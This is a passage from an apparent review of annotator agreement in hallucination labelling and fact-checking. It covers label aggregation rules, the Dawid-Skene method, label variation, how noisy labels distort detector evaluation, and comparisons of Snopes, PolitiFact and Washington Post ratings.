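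The comparison also favours rewriting in other ways. Up to six people had marked each answer, and six people are less likely to agree unanimously than four. If each person independently catches an error 80% of the time, all four will catch it in 41% of cases and all six in 26%. The rewriters also had better search tools than the original annotators, who used Wikipedia. Nobody checked whether the extra deletions were real errors. Liu and colleagues make a good case that rewriting produces more consistent labels, but a fair test of accuracy would give both groups the same tools and use answers whose errors are already known.

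Participants who didn't study computer science deleted about a quarter more text than those who did. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because many of the questions were about history or art, and most of the participants outside computer science came from the humanities. The choice between Google and GPT-4o made no significant difference.

### Two sets of annotators with few shared spans

*Real-World Summarization*, the study in which many crowdworkers marked too much text, found low agreement on which spans to mark. Two annotators read each of 496 short hotel descriptions, and the researchers compared their spans using F1. When spans only had to overlap to match, F1 was 0.34 for hotels with long source texts and 0.28 for those with short ones. When the annotators also had to choose the same error type, it fell to 0.20 and 0.11.

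The company's experts checked 60 of the marked spans and found no error in 32. If that share held for all the spans, and the two annotators' false alarms never overlapped, F1 would be below 0.5 even if both had found the same real errors. Much of the low overlap could therefore come from false alarms.

For another 120 descriptions, the researchers asked 30 people per description whether it contained an error. After removing people who failed an attention check, they had 19 to 22 judgments per description, and they used the share of people who saw a hallucination as the label. A simple count of words in common with the source had a correlation of 0.63 with that share, and a recent language inference model reached 0.67. With about 20 judgments per item, the share is a fairly precise estimate of how this crowd would vote. But it is a less reliable estimate of how unclear the description is,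 because some people who passed the check may still have been careless.

### Five claims and four error rates

Suppose five annotators check five claims, and the claims receive 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 flags. The error rate depends on the rule for combining the flags.

| Rule | Claims counted as errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| All annotators must flag it | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Majority | 2 of 5 | 40% |
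| Average share of annotators | 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 + 1 = 2.2 of 5 | 44% |
| One flag is enough | 4 of 5 | 80% |

None of these rules is right in general. Suppose 10% of claims are wrong, and each annotator independently catches 40% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the sound claims. With five annotators, the majority rule gives an error rate of about 3%, because most errors get fewer than three flags. Counting every claim with at least one flag gives about 30%, and two thirds of the flagged claims are sound. Averaging the share of annotators who flag each claim gives 8.5%, the same rate a single annotator would report on average, so it doesn't correct individual mistakes.

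Majority voting works well when annotators are usually right, as in FRANK. Counting a claim as an error if any annotator flags it makes sense when another person will review the flagged claims, because an error missed at this stage can't be recovered later. A soft label lets users apply any of these rules, but the published vote shares don't show which annotators gave which votes.

### Estimating who is reliable

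Majority voting counts every annotator equally. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a way to give reliable annotators more weight without knowing the right answers. For error labels, it works as follows:

1. Start with a rough probability that each claim is wrong, such as the share of annotators who flagged it.
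2. Treat these probabilities as if they were correct, and estimate each annotator's recall and false-alarm rate, along with the overall error rate.
3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability that each claim is wrong.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In step 3, let $\pi$ be the overall error rate. Let $a$ be the probability that the annotators would vote as they did if the claim were wrong, and $b$ the probability that they would do so if it were sound. The new probability that the claim is wrong is

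$$q = \frac{\pi a}{\pi a + (1-\pi) b}$$

The value $a$ is the product of the recall of each annotator who flagged the claim and the miss rate of each annotator who passed it. The value $b$ is the product of the false-alarm rate of each annotator who flagged it and one minus the false-alarm rate of each annotator who passed it.

Suppose that, of the same five claims, annotator V flagged four, W three, X two, and Y and Z only the one that everybody flagged. The starting probabilities add up to 2.2 errors, so $\pi$ is 0.44. V flagged every claim that might be wrong, so V has a recall of 100% but a false-alarm rate of 64%. X has a recall of 73% and a false-alarm rate of 14%.

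| Claim flagged by | Start | After one round | After two rounds | In the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0 |
| V, W | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0 |
| V, W, X | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 1 |
| All five | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The method produces the same 40% as the majority vote, and it treats X as a perfect annotator. Five claims are far too few to estimate anyone's reliability, but the example shows how the method can turn a 3–2 vote into near certainty.

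With more data and annotators of unequal accuracy, the method can overrule the majority. Suppose 20% of claims are wrong. One careful annotator has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, and two careless ones each have a recall of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. If only the careful annotator flags a claim, the probability that it is wrong is 90%. If only the two careless ones flag it, the probability is 5%. A majority vote would choose the less probable label in both cases.

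The method assumes that every claim has one true label, that annotators make their mistakes independently, and that each annotator is equally reliable on every claim. Factual checking can violate all three assumptions. If four annotators accept a wrong drug dose because it sounds plausible and a fifth looks it up and flags it, the method may estimate that the fifth often raises false alarms and give that person's votes less weight on other claims. If a claim has two reasonable readings, the method treats the people who chose the less popular one as mistaken. Its output is the probability that a claim is wrong given the votes, which cannot represent a claim that is true on one reading and false on another.

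### Is disagreement information or error?

Aroyo and Welty's *Truth Is a Lie* (2015) argues against the assumption that each item has a single correct label. On this view, disagreement can mean that the text is vague or ambiguous, and removing it discards information. Plank (2022) calls such disagreement human label variation, to distinguish reasonable differences from mistakes.

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to checking a summary against its source. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) had 50 crowdworkers label each of nearly 500 items, and concluded that the disagreements couldn't be dismissed as noise. ChaosNLI, a later dataset, has 100 labels for each of about 3,000 items. For most items, the disagreement persisted as researchers added labels.

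AmbiFC (2024) applies the argument to fact-checking, using about 10,000 claims compared with passages from Wikipedia. It found that annotators tended to disagree when wording was underspecified or when the evidence made a claim only probable. For example, the claim that a medicine "is available without a prescription" may be true in one country and false in another, and a single verdict would hide this from the reader.

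But a split vote doesn't show why people disagreed. Two flags out of five could mean that two people read an ambiguous sentence differently from the rest, or that two people noticed a wrong date that three overlooked. The soft label is 0.4 in both cases, so a detector that is certain the date is wrong would lose points for being certain. More labels would only give a more precise estimate of how many people overlook the date. A grey-area category, like the one in FaithBench, helps only if people who overlook an error can tell that the case is doubtful. When medical adjudicators disagreed about a chatbot's answer, there was also no simple way to tell whether the claim was unclear or a ruling was mistaken.

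### Asking annotators to judge their own reasons

In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate annotation errors from genuine disagreement. They took 500 inference items from ChaosNLI on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Four people labelled each item, with more than one label allowed, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label they chose, giving 1,933 explanations in total.

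At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations for each item, including their own, without names. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. They didn't have to agree on one answer, so an item could keep more than one label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if none of the people who had given it still accepted their own explanation.

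One text says that a newspaper preprint could cost just 5 or 6 cents, and another says that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator thought that the first text contradicted the second because it mentioned cents, not dollars. Two others left the question open because the first text gives a lowest price but no highest one. A fourth thought that the first text implied the second. The annotators who had chosen "contradiction" and "implied" later rejected their own explanations, so only the open answer remained. The original disagreement therefore looks like error rather than a legitimate difference of opinion.

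| Stage | Different labels across 500 items | Labels per item | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before review | 878 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Accepted by their own writer | 749 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Accepted by at least two of the other three | 642 | 1.28 | 0.69 |

If every item has at least one good label, the first round produced 378 labels beyond that minimum. Writers withdrew 129 labels, about a third of that number. The stricter test of acceptance by colleagues removed 236, more than three fifths. A large part of the disagreement was therefore error, but many items still had more than one label after every annotator had read everyone's reasons.

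The true share of errors is uncertain because neither test is reliable on its own. People may defend an explanation because they recognise it as their own, or reject a good one after reading a more persuasive alternative. In the newspaper example, two of the other three annotators accepted the explanation for "contradiction" that its writer had rejected. The opposite was common for the label that leaves the question open. Of the 153 explanations for that label that failed at least one test, 92 were accepted by their writer but not by the other annotators. The label resembles a verdict of "unsupported by the source", which annotators of summaries often have to give.

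All the items had been selected because people disagreed about them, so the proportions wouldn't apply to ordinary summaries. The procedure was also slow. Each of the four annotators spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second, or roughly 20 minutes per item for all four combined. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested automatic ways to find the errors, GPT-4 did best but still worse than people, and older detection methods did much worse.

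*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reanalyses the repeated judgments from the two rounds to estimate how difficult each item is and how the annotators consistently differ from one another. The Dawid–Skene method can't separate these two effects, because it assumes that an annotator is equally reliable on hard and easy items.

### What noisy labels do to detectors

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tested how much label errors matter to the people who build and compare detectors. Their benchmark, TRIVIA+, has 3,224 answers that three language models wrote from supplied documents, some very long. Annotators judged whether the documents supported each sentence of an answer.

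For the first part of the data, two people labelled each item, and two more joined if they disagreed. If there was still no clear majority, another two voted, for a maximum of six votes per item. The researchers then used the Dawid–Skene method to find and remove several weak annotators, and three of those who remained labelled each item in the rest of the data. A majority vote decided the label for each sentence, and an answer was labelled unfaithful if it contained even one unsupported sentence.

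After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time. When two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, that figure would have been at least 92%, so they probably made some of the same mistakes. Fleiss's kappa on items with three votes was 0.46.

A majority vote of three independent annotators who are each right 77% of the time is right only 87% of the time. Removing the weakest annotators should have improved this, but Chen and colleagues don't report by how much. The final labels, which they treat as clean, may therefore contain a substantial number of errors before any experiment begins.

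The researchers then made four noisy versions of the labels. In one, a language model did the labelling, and its labels were wrong about a quarter of the time. In the other three, they changed 15% of the labels:

- "Dissenting worker" uses the labels of selected annotators wherever they differ from the final verdict.
- "Dissenting label" replaces randomly chosen final verdicts with the vote of someone who disagreed.
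- "Random flip" reverses verdicts at random.

The table shows how accurate four detectors appear when scored against each version. The self-consistency check repeats the same question to a model several times and compares the answers for contradictions. The fine-tuned model was trained on labelled examples.

| Test labels | Self-consistency check | Model judge | Model judge with examples | Fine-tuned model |
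|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.7% | 74.9% | 73.8% | 72.7% |
| Dissenting worker | 71.0% | 72.4% | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| Dissenting label | 69.2% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 66.5% |
| Random flip | 57.8% | 66.4% | 65.6% | 60.5% |
| Labelled by a model | 74.7% | not scored | 93.0% | 68.5% |

The labels from a language model are the most misleading. The model judge with examples scores 93% on them, 19 points higher than on the clean labels, because it makes many of the same mistakes as the model that did the labelling. The fine-tuned model appears worse than it is. A developer who saw only these labels would pick the judge with examples by a wide margin, although it comes third of the four on the clean labels.

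Human disagreement lowers the scores much less than randomly flipping the same number of labels does. Chen and colleagues suggest that annotators disagree on hard items, where detectors are also often wrong. Changing the label on such an item can turn a detector's mistake into an apparent success. The numbers fit this explanation. If a detector was right on a share $c$ of the changed items, its measured accuracy changes by $0.15 \times (1 - 2c)$. The plain model judge lost 4.2 points on the dissenting labels, which implies it was right on about 64% of the changed items, compared with 75% overall. On the dissenting workers' items, the figure is about 58%.

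Random label flips should have lowered the self-consistency check's score by about 8 points, but it fell by 18. For both this detector and the fine-tuned model, the researchers chose a separate cut-off for each set of test labels to get the best F1 score. A different cut-off could explain the extra loss, so these two columns don't show the effect of noise alone.

Noise in the training labels mattered less. The fine-tuned model's F1 score fell from 0.663 with clean labels to between 0.631 and 0.643 with noisy ones. Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that realistic noise, concentrated on particular kinds of item, hurts detectors significantly, unlike random noise. But their training experiment showed no significant difference between the two kinds of noise. The test set has only 645 answers, so accuracy has a margin of error of about 3.5 points and a small difference would be hard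 to detect. The judge with examples barely changed, which they attribute to its using only a few labelled examples, whereas the fine-tuned model learned from the whole training set.

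## Fact-checking organizations judging the same claims

Fact-checkers at news organisations judge claims for a living, whereas most annotators in the studies so far were students, crowdworkers or specialists who labelled text for a short time. Researchers have measured how often these professionals agree by comparing published ratings of claims that two organisations both checked, or by hiring several fact-checkers to judge the same articles. One study of published ratings found a single real conflict among 749 claims. Studies with hired fact-checkers report kappas of about 0.4.

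### One conflict in 749 claims

For *“Fact-checking” fact checkers* (2023), Lee, Xiong and colleagues collected the roughly 22,000 fact-checks that two American organisations, Snopes and PolitiFact, published between January 2016 and August 2022. PolitiFact uses a six-point scale from True to Pants on Fire. Snopes uses a five-point scale from True to False, plus labels such as Miscaptioned, Scam and Satire.

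Snopes and PolitiFact both summarise the claim they are checking in a line or so. Lee and colleagues counted two fact-checks as a match if these summaries shared enough distinctive words, and 749 of Snopes's claims (6.4%) had a match at PolitiFact. After they merged Pants on Fire with False, the ratings were identical for 521 pairs (69.6%). They then read the other 228 pairs to find out why the ratings differed.

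| Reason for the different ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Snopes used a finer set of labels | 98 |
| The two focused on different aspects of the claim | 59 |
| The claims were similar but not the same | 57 |
| Snopes said Unproven, PolitiFact said False | 13 |
| The conclusions contradicted each other | 1 |

Snopes and PolitiFact both checked a claim that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise, and both found that salaries hadn't changed since 2009. Snopes rated it False, while PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because the budgets for lawmakers' offices had gone up. Lee and colleagues classed this as a difference in focus. In one of the 57 mismatched pairs, the ratings are consistent with each other, since Snopes rated "Five people died" during the Capitol riot as True and PolitiFact rated "Only one person died" that day as False.

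The one contradiction concerned a 2014 column in which the politician Ben Carson wrote that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should be deported and lose their citizenship. Snopes and PolitiFact both checked whether he had said this about illegal immigrants. Snopes rated the claim Mostly True because it thought "anyone" referred to them. PolitiFact rated it Mostly False because it thought the word could include any American.

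Merging neighbouring ratings explains little of the drop from 228 differences to one. After Lee and colleagues merged False with Mostly False and True with Mostly True, 193 pairs still differed. The rest of the reduction came from people who read both articles and judged that the organisations didn't really contradict each other. That judgement seems fair in the examples, but the published ratings don't include it, so anyone who uses them to train or test a detector still has different labels for about a quarter of the pairs.

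The reading also covered only the pairs that disagreed, as in most of the relabelling studies. Lee and colleagues had chosen their matching method by testing it on statements that two people had matched by hand for Lim's *Checking how fact-checkers check* (2018), and a quarter of the matches it proposed there were wrong. The 57 mismatched claims are also a quarter of the 228 disagreeing pairs. If the same share of the 521 agreeing pairs were mismatched, about 130 of the agreements would be between different claims. Those agreements would not show that the organizations judge the same claim alike, since any two competent fact-checkers would give the same rating to two unrelated false rumours.

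### The Washington Post and PolitiFact

The *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column rates misleading statements from one Pinocchio, for a shading of the facts, to four, for a "whopper". Lim compared its ratings with PolitiFact's for statements by candidates in the 2016 presidential campaign. Both had rated only about one statement in ten, and 77 were close enough to compare. The two fact-checkers agreed fairly well on obvious truths and outright falsehoods but much less on statements in the Half True to Mostly False range.

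A draft of the paper reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, according to the abstract quoted in a 2017 Marginal Revolution blog post, *Checking how fact-checkers check?* The published version found identical ratings on 49 of the 77 statements (64%) and a kappa of 0.47, according to The Washington Stand, an advocacy site. The usual form of kappa counts a disagreement between Half True and Mostly False as heavily as one between True and False, so it is a harsh measure for a scale on which most disagreements are between adjacent ratings.

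Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, compared the same two organisations on Donald Trump's statements during his first term. They searched the *Post*'s database of 30,573 false or misleading claims for the 513 statements that PolitiFact had rated Half True or worse. They found 397, so 22.6% were missing. This figure covers only the PolitiFact statements missing from the *Post*'s database. PolitiFact checked a tiny fraction of what the *Post* collected, because it picks statements that are significant and likely to spread, while the *Post* had set out to record all of Trump's false claims.

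Some of the missing statements may be ones that the *Post* checked but considered nearly accurate, since the database held only statements with at least two Pinocchios. Statements that PolitiFact rated Half True were missing 35% of the time, compared with about 20% for the worse ratings. Milder verdicts at the *Post* would produce that pattern, but so would a lack of interest in minor distortions.

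The *Post* and PolitiFact agreed moderately on how false statements were, with a correlation of 0.45 across the 109 statements rated on both scales. The *Post* gave its worst ratings to nearly all the statements PolitiFact rated Pants on Fire, but its Pinocchios for Half True statements looked almost random. Trump's claim to have won awards for environmental protection got four Pinocchios from the *Post*, while PolitiFact rated it Half True because he had received an award for donating land in New York State. Leaving out the milder statements probably lowered the correlation by narrowing the range of ratings.

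Markowitz and colleagues also report nearly complete agreement on whether a statement was true or false, but the study's design explains much of it. PolitiFact had already rated every statement in the main comparison Half True or worse, and every match came from the *Post*'s database of false or misleading statements, so no matched pair could have shown the *Post* calling a statement true. To look for conflicts, the researchers searched the database for the exact wording of 64 statements that PolitiFact had rated True or Mostly True, and found one. The *Post* may have considered the other 63 accurate, never checked them, or recorded them in different words.

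In a random sample of 100 PolitiFact statements, FactCheck.org had also checked 21, and Snopes had checked eight of those 21. None of the verdicts conflicted, but with only 21 statements, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as about 13%. FactCheck.org also usually stops working on a claim that turns out to be true, so it is least likely to publish the cases in which it would have contradicted a verdict of "false".

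### How merging scales makes and removes conflicts

To compare PolitiFact's six ratings with the *Post*'s four, researchers have to decide which ratings correspond. Lim's draft converted both to a scale from 1 to 5, with the *Post*'s Geppetto Checkmark, for true statements, at the accurate end. It then split each scale in two, putting Half True, Two Pinocchios and all better ratings on the accurate side. By this rule, 14 of 70 statements had received "completely opposite" ratings, which led to headlines about fact-checkers disagreeing on the truth.

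Poynter (2017), a journalism institute, objected that none of the statements had been rated true by one organisation and false by the other. Four of the conflicts were between Mostly False and Two Pinocchios, and three were between Half True and Three Pinocchios. These are adjacent ratings on opposite sides of the cutoff. Poynter counted 15 conflicts in the draft's table, so the remaining eight must have been two or three steps apart on the five-point scale. The criticism is therefore fair for about half the conflicts, but the rest look like real differences.

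Michelle Amazeen, a communication researcher, had earlier found much more consistency in fact-checks of television advertisements from the 2008 and 2012 campaigns, but she treated every degree of inaccuracy as the same because, she told Poynter, the two scales didn't correspond well. PolitiFact's editor, Angie Holan, suggested a looser match, in which One Pinocchio could mean Mostly True or Half True and Two Pinocchios could mean Half True or Mostly False. The table applies the three rules to five invented pairs of ratings and extends Holan's rule so that Three Pinocchios can mean Mostly False or False and Four Pinocchios can mean False or Pants on Fire.

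| PolitiFact | *Post* | Scales cut in half | Any inaccuracy counts the same | Holan's looser match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly False | Two Pinocchios | conflict | agree | agree |
| Half True | Three Pinocchios | conflict | agree | conflict |
| True | One Pinocchio | agree | conflict | conflict |
| Mostly False | Four Pinocchios | agree | agree | conflict |
| Mostly True | Four Pinocchios | conflict | agree | conflict |

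The same five pairs produce three conflicts, one or four, depending on the counting rule. A rule that treats all inaccuracy alike counts even the last pair as agreement, although one organisation found the statement largely accurate and the other called it a whopper. Holan's rule was meant to be lenient, but it is the strictest here because it distinguishes degrees of accuracy that the other rules ignore. None of the rules is wrong, but a reported rate of agreement means little without the rule used to calculate it. FaithBench's cut-offs similarly affected the ranking of models.

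### Seven newsrooms and one debate

The Duke Reporters' Lab, a university centre that studies fact-checking, followed seven news organisations during a presidential debate in October 2016. The organisations checked 81 different claims during and just after the debate (Tucker, 2016, *In live presidential debate coverage, fact-checkers draw similar conclusions*). More than one organisation checked 24 of these claims, and their conclusions differed on three.

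Trump said in a debate that Bill Clinton "was impeached", lost his licence to practise law and paid an $850,000 fine to Paula Jones, who had sued him. Politico led with the error, which was that the payment was a settlement, not a fine. The *New York Times* led with the impeachment and the licence and called the statement "mostly accurate". Both reported the same facts, including the settlement, but differed over which facts mattered most.

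On another claim, that Hillary Clinton had deleted 33,000 emails after receiving a subpoena, the *Times* gave a rating of "mostly true", Politico "misleading" and PolitiFact Half True. Politico pointed out that she had ordered the deletion before the subpoena arrived, which the *Times* left out. The disagreement seems to come more from a gap in the evidence than from a difference in emphasis, and an annotator who had read Politico's article might have changed their mind.

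### Giving several fact-checkers the same articles

Fact-checking organisations choose their own claims, so it is hard to know how they would rate the claims they passed over. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, avoided this by hiring three experienced freelance fact-checkers to research the same 207 articles. Facebook supplied the articles, favouring ones that were widely shared, that dealt with civic or health topics, or that its software flagged as likely to be false. The fact-checkers spent up to 30 minutes on each article. They discussed some of their disagreements about the first 20 articles and then worked alone.

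Three fact-checkers labelled each article true, misleading, false or "can't tell". All three chose the same label for 49.3% of articles, two of the three agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. Fleiss's kappa was 0.38. The fact-checkers also rated accuracy on several scales, and the average correlation between two fact-checkers' overall scores was 0.62. The correlation was lower for political articles (0.56) than for the others (0.69).

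Allen and colleagues reviewed the disagreements in the trial round and found reasoned differences, not carelessness. Four journalists with experience of American politics later rated the same articles, and their average scores correlated at 0.81 with the freelancers' averages. If everyone's ratings combined a shared judgement with independent individual error, the two groups' averages should have correlated at about 0.86. The measured figure is close, so averaging seems to remove much of the disagreement.

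For *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) needed verdicts on popular news articles within about a day of publication, before any organisation was likely to have published a check. They paid six professional fact-checkers from leading national news organisations $10 an article, and usually five of them judged each one. The fact-checkers rated the article's central claim as true, false, misleading or impossible to determine. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.42, which Aslett and colleagues call quite low.

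Aslett and colleagues used the most common verdict as the correct label when they tested whether searching online helps ordinary people recognise false news. They found that searching made people more likely to believe false or misleading articles, by 19% in one experiment that encouraged people to search. They then repeated the analysis with only those articles whose label would stay the same if one fact-checker changed their verdict. The effect was in the same direction, but on the yes-or-no measure it was no longer statistically significant in two of the four studies. This doesn't refute the finding, because any effect is harder to detect with fewer articles. But the effect was also weaker for articles that more fact-checkers agreed were false, so its size depended partly on which labels the researchers trusted.

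### Why the two kinds of study diverge

The gap between "one conflict in 749" and "a kappa of 0.4" comes partly from two different ways of counting agreement. The share of pairs with identical ratings is similar in both kinds of study. In the study by Allen and colleagues, the unanimous and split votes imply that two fact-checkers agreed on about 63% of articles. For Aslett and colleagues, the same share is an estimate based on the kappa and the mix of labels in their first experiment.

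| Study | Main labels available | Identical ratings, per pair | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 5, plus special categories | 70% | none given |
| Lim | 5 | 64% | 0.47 |
| Allen and colleagues | 4 | 63% | 0.38 |
| Aslett and colleagues | 3 | about 70% | 0.42 |

Lee and colleagues then checked whether the differing ratings really contradicted each other, and almost none did. Nobody has reported this check for the hired fact-checkers' disagreements in these two studies. Presumably, some of those disagreements were also cases where both fact-checkers distrusted an article but one rated it "misleading" and the other "false."

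The organisations probably agree somewhat more, though, because they had more labels to choose from and still matched about as often. One reason is which claims they choose to check. Only 11% of PolitiFact's fact-checks in the period that Lee and colleagues studied were rated True or Mostly True, against 29% at Snopes. Suppose that 60 of 100 claims are plainly false and 40 are doubtful, and that two fact-checkers give the same verdict on 95% of the plainly false ones and half of the doubtful ones. If both rate everything, they agree on 77 claims. Now suppose that each independently checks half of the plainly false claims but only one doubtful claim in ten. On average they share 15 plainly false claims and 0.4 doubtful ones, and agree on about 94% of those, though their judgement hasn't changed. Real organisations check more doubtful claims than this, as the ratings in the middle of their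 scales show, so the effect is smaller for them.

Matching claims by their wording filters out further disagreement. An organisation has to decide what a speaker is claiming before checking the claim. Two organisations that understood a statement differently would summarise it differently, and their fact-checks might then share too few words to be matched. By contrast, Allen's and Aslett's fact-checkers were given whole articles or their central claims, so their ratings reflected any disagreement about what an article was saying.

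The organisations also don't work independently. On 9 April 2021, Snopes rated as Unproven a claim that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact rated it False and cited the Snopes article. PolitiFact's verdict was firmer, but in other cases reading another organisation's work could bring verdicts closer together. Organisations tend to have several people work on a fact-check, while each hired fact-checker worked alone and quickly. A team's verdict should vary less than an individual's, just as averages did in the study by Allen and colleagues.

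Allen and colleagues warn against the common practice of training software on one fact-checker's ratings as if they were the truth. The half-truth dataset by Tang, Wang and Tung, for example, took its labels from PolitiFact alone, and the *Post* and PolitiFact agreed least on ratings in the middle of the scale. If a detector does badly on half-truths in such a dataset, that may be partly because it cannot predict one newsroom's rating habits.

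### Uscinski, Butler and Amazeen

Political scientists have argued about whether agreement between fact-checkers would prove anything. Uscinski and Butler (2013), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, objected that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact, and that they rate predictions about events that haven't happened yet. In their view, both habits rest on the assumption that facts are unambiguous, which leaves no room for real political debate about them.

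Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler (2013) had taken some of their examples from organisations that don't check facts regularly or consistently, generalised too far, and didn't measure how common the problems were. She also presented evidence that fact-checkers are highly consistent. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naïve)*, answered that consistency doesn't show accuracy, because fact-checkers who share a political bias would also agree with one another. He added that she ignored the difference between verifiable facts and contestable claims about the future or about the causes of political and economic events.

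Uscinski's point about accuracy applies to any group of annotators. The experiment by Allen and colleagues addresses a separate question, whether political bias explains the agreement, and offers some evidence that it does not. They also had 1,128 Americans rate the articles from the headline and opening lines. The average rating of about a dozen people, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, correlated with the fact-checkers' ratings about as well as those ratings correlated with one another. In both parties, people who knew more about politics agreed with the fact-checkers more. If the verdicts were mostly liberal opinion, well-informed Republicans should have agreed with them less than other Republicans did. However, Republicans as a whole agreed with the fact-checkers less than Democrats did, and this test would not detect a bias that the balanced groups shared.

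The objection to rating multiple facts together has held up well. Politico and the *Times* disagreed over a sentence containing three facts, and separate ratings for the impeachment, the licence and the payment would have left only the word "fine" in dispute. But separate ratings can miss a misleading overall impression, which PolitiFact considers when it decides what to check. On claims about causes, Lee and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Marietta and colleagues in which three fact-checking organisations agreed about the existence of climate change but not about the consequences of the national debt. Uscinski would predict disagreement over economic consequences.

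AEI, an American think tank, complained in a 2025 commentary that fact-checkers' codes of practice never define "fact". Its example was an August 2025 FactCheck.org headline saying there was "no evidence" for Trump's claim of rigged job numbers. AEI argues that nobody can prove an absence of evidence, because nobody can search all existing information. Taken that strictly, the standard would rule out almost any statement about missing evidence. But "unproven" does differ from "false", and that distinction accounts for 13 of the rating differences between Snopes and PolitiFact. Annotators face it too whenever a model's claim has no source, and DeepFact's "inconclusive" label is one way to handle it.

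*Fact checking what matters* (July 2026) proposes that fact-checkers ask how a claim would change the understanding of someone who believed it. By this standard, getting the type of a plane wrong may not matter, but reporting that a healthy person has died makes a claim substantively false. Fact-checkers would no longer have to rank small inaccuracies on a six-point scale. They would still have to decide which details are material, and Politico and the *Times* had already disagreed on the question of a fine or a settlement.
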